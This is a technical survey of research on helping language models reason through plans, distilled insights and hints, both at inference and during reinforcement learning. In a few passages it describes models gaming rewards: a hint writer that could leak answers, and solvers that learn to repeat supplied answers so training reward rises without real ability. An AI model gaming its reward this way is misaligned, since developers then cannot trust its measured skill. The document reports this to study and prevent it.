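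*CRISP* (Vetzler, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) used Mixtral-8x22B to condense about 140,000 solutions to mathematics and programming problems into plans of three to five steps, without equations or code. Another model rejected 9% of the plans as unclear, incomplete or otherwise poor. Llama-3.1-70B then made ten attempts at each remaining problem with the plan and ten without it. Fewer than 5% of the plans lowered the number of correct answers, although many may have made no difference.

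Writing a plan from the problem alone was harder. Vetzler and colleagues had one model do this and another solve the problem using the plan. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of school contest problems. The small model is Granite-3.1-8B and the large one is Llama-3.1-70B.

| Who wrote the plan | Small solver | Large solver |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the solver reasons step by step) | 49.3 | 67.2 |
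| Small model, without special training | 49.6 | 65.8 |
| Large model, without special training | 53.2 | 70.2 |
| Small model, trained on condensed plans | 60.6 | 73.1 |

Before training, the small model's plans barely helped it and slightly hurt the large solver. After training on condensed plans, it wrote better plans than the large model did. A model can therefore learn, at least partly, to foresee how a solution will go from solutions to other problems. Training only on programming plans still raised the large solver's MATH score to 71.9%, so the small model must have learned something about planning in general. The size of the gain is less certain, because with Llama-3.1-8B as the small model, the same training raised the score only from 51.5% to 54.5%.

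In *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 to name the core techniques needed for competition problems, including some from the Putnam, without writing a proof. According to o3-mini, which graded the answers, both models mostly made shallow guesses, usually naming one or two easy ideas and missing more central ones.

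The researchers switched off the models' long reasoning for this test, because a reasoning model often works through the whole proof first and then summarises it. A good outline from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it can plan a proof before working it out, and the model can't produce an outline this way for problems it can't solve.

### Insights distilled from attempts

Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, first condensed attempts at problems into short insights, then trained a model to predict such insights before any attempt. Qwen3 models made the initial attempts, and the stronger o4-mini read them and wrote the insights, which the paper calls abstractions. An insight might describe a technique, state a useful lemma or warn of a common mistake.

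One example is an AIME problem that requires finding the probability that a random set of the 15 divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The insight is to describe each divisor by the exponents of its prime factors. The least common multiple takes the largest exponent of each prime in the set. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the set must include a multiple of 3⁴ and a multiple of 5², which can be the same divisor.

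The solver still has to count the sets. There are 2¹⁵ in total, of which 2¹² lack 3⁴, 2¹⁰ lack 5² and 2⁸ lack both. That leaves 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904 sets, so the probability is 109/128.

A small model trained by Qu and colleagues wrote this insight, which contains a mistake. For an example where the least common multiple is 200, the model wrote that any suitable set must include 8, 25 or 200, but 40 and 50 also have 200 as their least common multiple. The general idea is still right, and the solver used it in its reasoning.

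To make sure that o4-mini's insights didn't leak answers, the researchers gave a model each insight without the problem and sampled 16 answers. An insight passed only if all 16 were wrong. Like a text search for the answer, this test can miss an insight that gives away most of the solution.

The researchers also tested insights on 90 ARC-style puzzles, with Qwen3-4B as the solver. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how a coloured grid changes, and the solver has to work out the rule.

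| Attempts per puzzle | Solved without an insight | Solved with an insight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 26.5% |
| 16 | 24.7% | 33.2% |

Four attempts with an insight solved more puzzles than sixteen without one. With sixteen attempts in both cases, the insight led to about eight more solved puzzles. These figures count only the solver's attempts, not the work of producing the insights.

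Qu and colleagues tested combinations of writer and solver models on school mathematics, and most combinations gained nothing. Insights helped consistently only when o4-mini wrote them in some detail and the solver was capable enough to follow them.

### Training a writer and a solver together

For a new problem, there may be no successful attempts to condense. Qu and colleagues therefore trained a small model to write insights from the problem alone. It first learned to imitate o4-mini's insights, after the researchers had removed those that didn't raise another model's success rate. Reinforcement learning then improved the writer and a separate solver, with these rewards:

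- **Writer:** the share of the solver's attempts that succeed with the insight.
- **Solver:** 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one when the prompt includes an insight, and always 0 when it doesn't.

The solver gets zero reward on prompts without an insight, to stop it from ignoring the insights. If correct answers to these prompts earned a reward, the solver could improve by learning to solve problems directly. A penalty also keeps its behaviour on these prompts close to what it was before.

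The writer could also cheat by solving the problem itself and including the answer in the insight. The researchers instructed it not to reveal solutions and used a language model to check for answers. No similar fix exists for problems that are far too hard or too easy for the solver. The solver fails or succeeds on these regardless of the insight, so the writer learns nothing from them.

The solver was Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives its accuracy on AIME 2025 before training, after standard reinforcement learning without insights, and after RLAD.

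| Solver | No insight | Average over four insights | Best of four insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.75% | 36.25% | 40.00% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 37.92% | 34.90% | 39.79% |
| RLAD | 38.04% | 42.45% | 48.33% |

Without insights, RLAD and standard training gave almost the same accuracy. With insights, the RLAD solver gained 4.4 points and the solver with standard training lost three points, so a solver may need practice with insights before they help. On a 30-problem contest, 4.4 points is a little more than one problem. The accuracies in the last column are higher because the researchers picked the best insight after they knew which answers were correct, which a user without a way to check answers couldn't do.

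Insights can also distract a solver. On the easier AMC 2023 contest, they lowered the untrained solver's accuracy from 86.4% to 78.0%. After RLAD training, they raised accuracy slightly, from 87.3% to 88.4%.

The small model's insights also helped a much stronger solver, o4-mini, whose accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.8% with one attempt and from 84.8% to 90.0% with four attempts. But the small model had learned from insights that o4-mini wrote, and it may have been repeating some of them. When Qu and colleagues tried to train one model both to write insights and to solve problems, it quickly lost the ability to propose insights.

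### Learning foresight from hindsight

Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, propose that one model should learn to condense, foresee and solve. Their method, called hindsight hierarchies, uses problems with known solutions, including ones the model can't yet solve. It repeats the following steps:

1. The model reads a problem and its solution and writes a detailed plan. It then shortens the plan to a coarser idea, and can repeat this for more levels.
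2. Training teaches the model to predict the coarsest idea from the problem alone, and then to expand it into the detailed plan.
3. Training also teaches the model to write the solution from the problem and the plans, and to get better at condensing.
4. The updated model condenses the next batch of solutions.

Suppose a model has to prove that the numbers from 1 to m add up to m(m + 1)/2. The coarse idea is "induction on m". A detailed plan would be to check the formula for m = 1, assume it for m, add m + 1 to both sides, and rearrange the result into the formula for m + 1. On a new problem, the model would first predict the coarse idea, then the detailed plan, and then attempt the proof.

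A condensed solution may contain ideas that nobody could have predicted. In the school contest problem, "compare n³ + 5 with n³ + 125" is a poor target for training because 125 appears nowhere in the problem. "Look for a similar expression that n + 5 does divide" is a better one. Simon and colleagues tell the model to write plans that someone could plausibly have followed from the start, but they acknowledge that ideas found in hindsight may still be unsuitable as targets.

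When a program such as Lean can check solutions, the method also tests the plans. The model writes several plans for the same problem, then tries to solve it with each one without seeing the known solution. Each plan's score depends mostly on how often these attempts succeed, and the plan with the best score goes into the training data. A high score doesn't prove that the plan helped, since the model may have ignored it. The missing comparison is with attempts made without any plan.

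Simon and colleagues have written software for the method but have not yet run experiments, so it is unknown whether it works.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, training models to forecast their own mistakes from the task alone. A copy of the model that has also seen a failed attempt and the correct answer evaluates each word of the forecast, and training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's. Adding this to standard reinforcement learning raised a four-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2026 from 54.6% to 70.8%.

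However, the results give little support to written outlines. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to forecast what knowledge a task would require, which is closer to an outline than a forecast of mistakes. The gap between model and copy shrank by 47% and 30% in two runs for forecasts of mistakes, but hardly changed for forecasts of knowledge.

The models also didn't need to write their forecasts down. The gains on AIME came without any written forecast. On simulated household tasks, one of four trained models succeeded five percentage points more often when it stated its forecast before acting, while the other three changed by at most 11 successes in 800 attempts. Writing a forecast carries a risk, because a wrong one stays in the model's context for the rest of the task. In one case, the model had to move two objects and could carry only one at a time, but its forecast applied that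 limit to the destination.

### One small model hints to another

Hossain, Zhou and colleagues' *HintMR* (2026) gives the solver one hint at a time, and the solver adds to its solution before getting the next. Later hints can therefore respond to the solver's work, unlike an outline written in advance. GPT-5.2 first wrote hints for 101 olympiad-style problems by condensing their solutions, and people corrected the hints. A seven-billion-parameter model then learned to write the next hint from only the problem and a partial solution, so it had to work out the next step itself.

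The table shows how many problems two small models solved. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempted 29 problems from AIME 2024, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted 75 olympiad-style problems.

| Source of hints | AIME 2024, of 29 | Olympiad-style, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 35 |
| Small model, before training | 8 | 27 |
| Small model, after training | 10 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2, with the solution in view | 20 | 59 |

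On the olympiad-style problems, hints from the untrained small model hurt performance, as the untrained planner's did in *CRISP*. Training made the small model's hints useful, but GPT-5.2's helped far more. GPT-5.2 had seen the solutions, but it is also a much stronger model, so the gap doesn't measure only the benefit of seeing them. It also wrote about twelve hints for each AIME problem, which together may give away most of a solution.

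The AIME solver's score without hints is probably too low, because its answers averaged only about 930 tokens, whereas reasoning models usually write many thousands on such problems. Some of the benefit of hints may come from making the solver work in stages.

Hossain and colleagues also had the trained hint writer solve problems with its own hints, which comes closest to a self-written outline. Over eight runs, its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 18.1% to 29.3%. On 15 problems from AIME 2025, its score fell from 9.2% to zero. Hints from GPT-5.2 didn't help on those 15 problems either. This may be because GPT-5.2 had seen only the final answers, not full solutions, but the problems may also have been too hard for the solver.

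### No outside information, but a wider search

A sceptic can object that a self-written outline tells the model nothing it didn't already have. If a problem depends on one rare idea, the model must find that idea whether it writes the outline first or goes straight to the solution. Wang, Li and colleagues write the chance of success through a particular technique as a product:

chance of naming the technique × chance of completing the proof once it is named

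Writing the technique down first doesn't by itself make either factor larger. This fits the contest programming results, where models did no better on average with their own editorials than from scratch.

The objection applies less to models trained to write outlines, because their training draws on solutions to other problems. Even without that training, asking a model for several different outlines can change which ideas it tries.

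Suppose a model chooses the right approach to a problem 1% of the time, and solves the problem half the time when it does. A hundred ordinary attempts give it a 39% chance of at least one success. If it instead lists ten different approaches, one of which is right, and makes ten attempts with each, its chance is 99.9%. Listing the approaches raises the number of attempts that use the right one from an average of 1 to 10, without giving the model any new knowledge.

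A wider search can also do harm. If the model already chose the right approach 99% of the time, spreading its attempts evenly over ten approaches would lower the success rate of a single attempt from about 50% to 5%. And if the right approach isn't on the list, all hundred attempts will fail.

In 2024, Wang, Cassano and colleagues built a method called PlanSearch on this idea. A model first writes three to six observations about a programming problem. The system then forms every combination of up to two of them, including none, so four observations give eleven combinations. From each combination, the model derives further observations, and the system combines those in the same way. The model turns each of the resulting combinations into a plan, writes a second plan assuming the first is wrong, and turns both into programs. This usually gives 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations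 may be false, but they still lead the model to different ideas.

The researchers first tested how much success depends on the plan. They took 75 problems that GPT-4o-mini solved some of the time, had it write five plans for each, and sampled 25 programs from every plan. The success rates for individual plans clustered near 0% and 100%. If plans made no difference, a problem with a 50% success rate would yield about 12 working programs out of 25 from each plan, and almost never all 25.

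So once a model has picked a plan, more attempts with that plan often add little. The result doesn't show that writing plans helps on average, because a model can also pick a bad plan.

The next table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved within 200 attempts. The middle column shows results when the model writes a single plan before each program, without combining observations.

| Model | Ordinary attempts | One plan per program | PlanSearch |
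|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

PlanSearch often lowered the success rate of a single attempt, including for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gained the most over 200 attempts. This is the same trade-off as in the example above. Methods whose programs used more varied ideas, as judged by a language model, had larger gains. Planning also takes extra computation, but the results were similar when methods used equal computation, provided the budget was large enough.

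The early reasoning model o1-mini gained almost nothing from PlanSearch. It already solved nine out of ten problems, so it had little room to improve, and it may also try several ideas in its own reasoning. Current models reason at greater length, so they might gain little as well.

A wider search is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct solutions. Programming problems come with a few sample tests. By discarding programs that failed these tests, PlanSearch with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 77.1% with 20 submissions instead of 200.

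Qu and colleagues made a similar comparison on AIME 2025. For each problem, a model with standard training wrote 256 solutions, while the RLAD pair wrote 16 insights and 16 solutions from each insight, also 256 in total. The model with standard training solved 65% of the problems at least once, and the RLAD pair solved 71%. With 65,536 solutions each per problem, the figures were 82% and 87%. Solutions based on different insights were also less alike than solutions written without any. This is good evidence that the insights widened the search, although the two solvers were trained differently, which may explain part of the gap.

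## Training with hints and then taking them away

Developers can also give a model hints only during training. They add hints to problems the model can't solve, reward the attempts that then succeed, and later test the model without hints. *A Survey on Hint-Based RLVR* (2026) covers a growing number of such methods. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the final answers.

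### Why a model learns nothing from eight failures

Most of these methods build on GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then compares each attempt with its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. The table shows what happens with groups of eight attempts.

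| Correct attempts | Group average | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from it. One success is enough to produce an update.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. For p = 0.1%, the probability of such a mixed group is 0.8%. If a hint raises p to 20%, the probability of a mixed group rises to 83%.

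Problems that a model cannot solve from scratch can make up much of the training data. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, failed to solve more than half of the problems in one large mathematics collection, even with 32 attempts at each.

They first tried methods that needed no hints. Encouraging more random word choices made the model's output chaotic without making more problems solvable. Rewarding a group of attempts for containing a success didn't help either, since most of these groups contained none. Training the model to imitate full written solutions lowered its AIME 2025 score from 48.1% to 33.9%.

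### POPE and the shortest useful opening

POPE uses the opening of a known solution as a hint. Qu and colleagues counted a problem as hard if Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed it 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Their main experiments used 256 hard problems. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the known solution at evenly spaced points to get openings of different lengths.
2. Let the untrained model attempt the problem with these openings, and keep the shortest one that leads to a success. If none does, use a random opening that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
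3. Train on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems. The hinted prompt tells the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops.
4. Test the model without hints.

The reward applies only to what the model writes itself, so it never learns to copy the opening directly. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without hints. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT tournament.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
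|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 77.3 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 82.6 | 37.8 | 67.5 |
| Hard and 256 easier | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 82.5 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| Hard and 256 easier, with hints | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 83.9 | 38.1 | 67.2 |
| Hard and 1,000 easier | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 83.8 | 37.0 | 60.1 |
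| Hard and 1,000 easier, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 84.3 | 40.5 | 70.4 |

With hints, the model solved roughly 25 more of the hard training problems within 16 attempts, a gain of about 10 percentage points. Qu and colleagues also highlight AIME scores of up to 58% with one attempt and 83% with 16, compared with 48% and 77% for the untrained model. Those scores match the run with 256 easier problems, but the same run without hints reached 57% and 82.5%, so most of the gain came from ordinary training. The hints made more difference on HMMT, which is harder.

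Hints helped most when the training set contained many easier problems. Without hints, adding 1,000 easier problems cut single-attempt success on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%, because the model kept improving on problems where it already earned rewards. Hints prevented nearly all of that loss.

The untrained model could solve some of the hard problems. In new attempts it solved 0.6% of them on average, and ordinary training raised pass@16 to 32.9%. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on just one hard problem, it often earned no reward until it succeeded by chance, and then it learned the problem quickly. Hints make that first success come sooner.

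### Why the skill carries over

Qu and colleagues explain the transfer as a kind of stitching. The hint lets the model learn to finish a solution from partway through, so without the hint it only has to reach a similar point by itself.

To get much better at solving problems from scratch, a model trained with hints must become more likely to think of the key idea, as well as better at finishing the solution. In Problem A from the chain model, the solver finds the rare idea once in a thousand tries and gets each of the four routine steps right 80% of the time. If practice with the idea supplied raised that 80% to 95%, success from scratch would only rise from 0.04% to 0.08%.

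According to Qu and colleagues, this happens because reasoning models go back over earlier steps. A model given an idea in its prompt often restates or rederives it. These sentences are part of the model's own attempt, so if the final answer is correct, training makes the model more likely to write them again.

To test this, they changed the instruction in the hinted prompt to tell the model to use the partial solution without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning it. The model then solved more of the hinted problems but did worse on the unhinted ones, as the explanation predicts. The instruction may also have changed other behavior, such as how fully the model writes out its reasoning.

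One training problem shows the difference. In it, n positive numbers are arranged in a circle, and each is divided by the square root of the sum of its own square and the squares of the next k numbers. The task is to find the smallest upper limit on the sum of these fractions. The hint suggests making each number far smaller than the one before, which brings the sum close to 6 when n = 8 and k = 2. After training with the original instruction, the model considered making the later numbers very small even without the hint. After training with the new instruction, it tried making all the numbers equal, which gives a sum of only 4.6.

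POPE also trains on unhinted problems, which could account for some of the improvement. In one experiment in *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on hinted problems, and accuracy on the unhinted versions still rose. It rose more slowly when every hint covered most of the solution, because the model then got little practice on the early part of the solution.

They also trained the model on one problem with a different problem and its full solution in the prompt. When the two problems were related, the trained model solved the one it had practised 63% of the time within four attempts, and the one it had only read 60% of the time. After ordinary training on the first problem alone, it solved that problem 18% of the time. Putting an unrelated problem in the prompt brought no such gain. The experiment covered only three problems, but it suggests that a model can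 learn from a solution in its prompt without being rewarded for reproducing it.

### Abstract cues and bare answers

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested which kind of hint works best in training. In its method, NuRL, the model sees a problem with its correct answer, explains why the answer is right, and condenses the explanation into a hint. The model first trains without hints until it stops improving. After that, whenever all eight of its attempts at a problem fail, it makes eight more, seven of them with the hint.

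They compared four kinds of help. For the school contest problem about n + 5 and n³ + 5, these might be:

- **Abstract cue:** think about remainders when one polynomial divides another.
- **Partial steps:** the first quarter of a worked solution.
- **Explanation:** an argument for why 290 is correct.
- **Bare answer:** 290, with a warning not to accept it blindly.

The abstract cue led to the best results on tests without hints, followed by partial steps, explanations and the bare answer. When the prompt included the answer, the model often learned to repeat it, which earned a reward in training but didn't help once the answer was removed.

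Hints also lowered scores when the model didn't need them. Llama 3.2 3B scored 56.9% on the MATH 500 test after ordinary training and 58.0% after NuRL. When Chen and colleagues gave hints on every problem, it scored about 53%, whether the hints started at the beginning or after the plateau.

The next table gives average accuracy on six tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary training | With its own hints | With hints from o4-mini |
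|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| OctoThinker 3B | 42.6 | 44.4 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.3 | 80.1 | 80.7 |

Self-written hints gave modest gains of 0.8 to 1.8 points. A stronger hint writer roughly doubled those gains here, but *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* found no advantage in using one. Its model averaged 54.1% on six mathematics tests after training without hints, about 56% with hints from GPT-5, and between 56.4% and 58.3% when it kept writing its own new hints during training.

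### Success within 1,024 attempts

Chen and colleagues also measured pass@1024 for Llama, to see whether training had made new problems solvable. Ordinary training brought little or no gain. Training with hints raised pass@1024 from about 86% to 94% on a set of questions about dates, and from about 64% to 70% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. On MATH 500, the untrained model already reached 96.4%, and neither method improved on that.

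The GPQA result is weak evidence of new ability because the questions have four answer options. A model that guessed at random would get almost every question right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a model can raise its pass@1024 just by varying its guesses more. Llama's single-attempt accuracy hardly changed, from 28.0% to 28.3%, and random guessing would give 25%. Chen and colleagues report a pass@1024 of 95.2% with hints from o4-mini, but single-attempt accuracy was still only 28.4%.

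The result on dates is more convincing. Those questions are normally multiple-choice too, but single-attempt accuracy also rose, from 57.1% to 61.7%.

### Hints that a model comes to rely on

A model whose reward rises during training with hints may still fail without them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, found that hints containing parts of the solution made the training reward climb quickly while accuracy on MATH 500 stalled. Their method, which uses abstract strategic hints and gives less weight to unstable updates, raised the average mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B to 42.9%, from 39.9% with ordinary training. The abstract hints alone accounted for 2.2 points of that gain.

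Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a correct attempt depends on its hint. They compare the probability that the model would write exactly that attempt with the hint and without it. The natural logarithm of the ratio, averaged over correct attempts, is the hint reliance, and it gives a lower limit:

success without the hint ≥ success with the hint × e^(−reliance)

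If half of the hinted attempts succeed and reliance is 3, at least 2.5% of unhinted attempts succeed. If reliance is 10, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.002%. The actual rate may be higher, as with the theorem linking a hint's size in bits to unaided success.

Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints alongside the solver. The hint writer is given the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution. Its reward is higher when its hint leads to a mixture of successes and failures, and lower when the successes rely heavily on the hint. In practice, they divide reliance by the length of the attempt, so a low value doesn't guarantee that total reliance is low. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a thousand tokens.

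The penalty made hints shorter and less detailed. For a geometry problem about the path of a moving intersection point, the hint writer trained with the penalty used 18 words to suggest expressing the point through a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. With this hint, 13% of attempts succeeded. A hint writer trained without the penalty used 108 words to set up the coordinates and equations, and 38% of attempts with that hint succeeded.

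But a short hint can still leak the answer. Another problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid. Its hint gives the result as just above 25, and the correct answer is exactly 25.

A seven-billion-parameter solver averaged 41.1% across six mathematics tests after ordinary training, 42.7% with hints but no penalty, and 44.2% with the penalty. For a three-billion-parameter solver, the averages were 21.9%, 23.7% and 24.6%. However, each training step took 2.6 times as long as in ordinary training for the larger solver and 3.8 times as long for the smaller one. Some of the total gain may come from the extra computation.

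### Correcting for the missing hint

Agrawal and colleagues argue in *Off-Context GRPO* that training on hinted problems optimises for the wrong goal. Suppose a model can use either a shortcut, which always works with the hint and never without it, or a sound method, which works 30% of the time either way. Rewarding success on hinted problems favours the shortcut, but a model that always takes it will score zero when tested without hints.

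The correction for hinted attempts weights each one by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. If a problem's success rate is p without the hint and q with it, the average weight is p/q for successes and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for failures. For p = 1% and q = 50%, successes count for 0.02 on average and failures for 1.98. A solution the model would rarely write without the hint therefore has little effect on training. When hinted attempts were treated as unhinted, without this correction, the training reward eventually collapsed.

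The hints showed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the reference solution. For the seven-billion-parameter model, Agrawal and colleagues used 595 MATH problems, each of which it had failed 64 times. They gave each problem the shortest hint that led to at least one correct solution in eight attempts. The smaller models had their own sets of hard problems.

The table compares average accuracy with one attempt on three mathematics tests, without hints. The researchers built their own versions of the earlier methods.

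| Training | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Hints, method of Setlur and colleagues | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| Hints, POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Hints with the correction | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

Uncorrected hints helped the largest model most. With the smallest model, one method did worse than ordinary training. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that small models have more trouble working without the hint. These Qwen2.5 models also don't usually reason at length, so they may rarely revisit a hint, which POPE depends on. The results for the two smaller models come from single training runs.

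The correction didn't reliably increase the range of problems that models could solve. Average pass@16 rose from 49.6% to 51.4% for the largest model but fell slightly for the other two. Even on the 595 training problems, the largest model solved only 14.8% within 16 attempts after training with the correction, compared with 7.0% after ordinary training.

### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used solvers with about four billion parameters or fewer, and the largest had seven or eight billion. Setlur and colleagues report one of the biggest improvements at that size. Llama 3.1 8B, which they had first trained to reason at length, improved from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025 and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. It scored over 10 points higher than models trained with the other methods they tested.

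Developers have also used hints in much larger models. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding partial sketches of the reasoning to hard problems while training ERNIE 5.0, the flagship model of the Chinese company Baidu. The share of the sketch that the model sees depends on how well it first did on the problem and shrinks as training continues. Use in a commercial model suggests the method is practical at scale, but a comparison of training with and without hints would be stronger evidence that it helps.

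Withdrawing hints on a schedule can harm training. In *ADHint* (2025), a model trained with steadily shrinking hints chose words more and more randomly late in training, and its performance collapsed. The paper's own method instead bases the amount of help on each problem's difficulty.

### New abilities or rare ones

Hints in training might give a model a new ability, or they might make it use one that it had but rarely showed. The second applies to the problems in Setlur and colleagues' main experiment, which the base model could already solve on rare attempts. It had failed each problem 512 times, but the researchers kept sampling until it produced a correct solution, then used parts of those solutions as hints. Hints from a different model, Qwen3-4B, worked about equally well, so an outside source added little.

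The model also learned to do more than repeat its hints. On one problem, many of the hints mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90% of hinted attempts. During training it gradually switched to Dirichlet's theorem, the successful strategy, which it already knew but had tried in fewer than 2% of attempts. Its unhinted attempts changed in the same way.

The theory behind *Off-Context GRPO* also fits this reading. With an exact correction, the average update from hinted attempts equals the average update from unhinted ones. Hints then make useful attempts easier to find, but the model could learn the same things from enough unhinted attempts. The version used in practice is approximate because it corrects each token separately and limits the size of each update.

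Some results are harder to explain if training with hints only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In that case, the advantage over the untrained model should shrink as the number of attempts grows, because the untrained model would eventually find the same solutions. In Setlur and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, the advantage grew to 18 points with eight attempts and 28 with 64. Those were new problems, so the model had learned something that applied beyond the solutions in its hints. It may have learned to combine familiar steps in ways it had almost never tried.

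A clearer test of new ability would use problems that depend on a fact or technique the model has never encountered. Qu and colleagues expect that partial solutions may not be enough for these problems, and that developers may have to train the model on the missing knowledge directly.

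## Human strategies in research mathematics and physics

Researchers who use models in their own work also give them hints, usually a sentence or two rather than a prepared outline. Several have published what they told a model before it succeeded. Most of these accounts don't show what the model could do without the hint, so they aren't evidence of whether the hint helped.

### Two general methods at the Mathematical Olympiad

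Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems of the 2025 olympiad within days of their release, too soon for them to be in its training data. The model solved five. Huang and Yang had added a sentence to the statements of two of these five, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry (describing shapes with coordinates and equations) for the other.

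Problem 1 shows how little such a hint reveals. For a whole number n of at least 3, the points (a, b) with positive whole coordinates and a + b at most n + 1 form a triangle. The task is to cover all these points with n different lines and work out how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

Induction reduces the problem for each n to a smaller case. The edge of the triangle contains 3n − 3 of the points. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of those, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is at least 4, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line and the points on it leaves a triangle one size smaller, n − 1 lines, and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, where the possible numbers of sunny lines are 0, 1 and 3. A solver told to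 use induction still has to think of counting the points on the edge.

Huang and Yang included the hints from the start, so they had no evidence that Gemini would fail without them. They argued that the hints mainly saved computation, because a system with many agents would assign one of them to try induction anyway. A later version of the paper supports this. When they deleted the two hint sentences and changed nothing else, Gemini still solved both problems but used more computation. Grok-4 and GPT-5 then solved the same five problems without hints. If Gemini would have tried induction in one attempt out of four anyway, the hint supplied only two bits of information.

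The procedure around the model mattered much more. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft. Huang and Yang gave it a second budget to improve the draft, then alternated between prompts for finding errors and prompts for correcting them, and accepted a solution only if it passed five checks. Gemini scored 85.7% with this procedure, compared with 31.6% for the best of 32 single drafts. The checking and correcting prompts contained no ideas about particular problems.

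All three models still failed Problem 6, so it would be a better test of a hint than either problem that received one.

### A warm-up for a black-hole equation

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) collects case studies from several sciences. In one, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes unchanging waves around a rotating black hole. A symmetry is a transformation that turns every solution of the equation into another solution. Lupsasca had recently found three unexpected symmetries and published them in a paper that the model couldn't access.

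| Question | Time spent reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The black-hole equation | 5 min 13 s | Wrong: no symmetries beyond trivial ones |
| In a new conversation, the same equation for empty, flat space | 10 min 27 s | Right |
| In that conversation, the black-hole equation again | 18 min 9 s | Right |

A warm-up, unlike an outline, contains none of the solution's steps. Lupsasca supplied an easier question, about flat space, and GPT-5 Pro answered both that question and the black-hole one itself. The warm-up also differs from a decomposition, because the flat-space answer is not part of the black-hole answer.

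Choosing a good warm-up still takes knowledge, and this one was very close to the target. The flat equation uses the distance ρ from an axis and the height z along it. The black-hole equation uses a radial coordinate r and x, the cosine of the angle from the axis. With M for the black hole's mass and a for its spin, the substitution

ρ = √((r² − 2Mr + a²)(1 − x²)), z = (r − M)x

turns the black-hole equation into the flat one. A solver that already knows the flat symmetries can therefore get the others by rewriting them in the new coordinates, once it has found the substitution. Lupsasca mentions a change of coordinates as one of the routes GPT-5 Pro may have taken.

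The evidence that the warm-up made the difference is one failure without it and one success with it. If GPT-5 Pro had a 50% chance of answering correctly each time, with or without a warm-up, a failure followed by a success would happen a quarter of the time. GPT-5 Pro also reasoned more than three times as long in the successful attempt. A better test would repeat the original question many times in new conversations and also try an unrelated easy equation as the warm-up.

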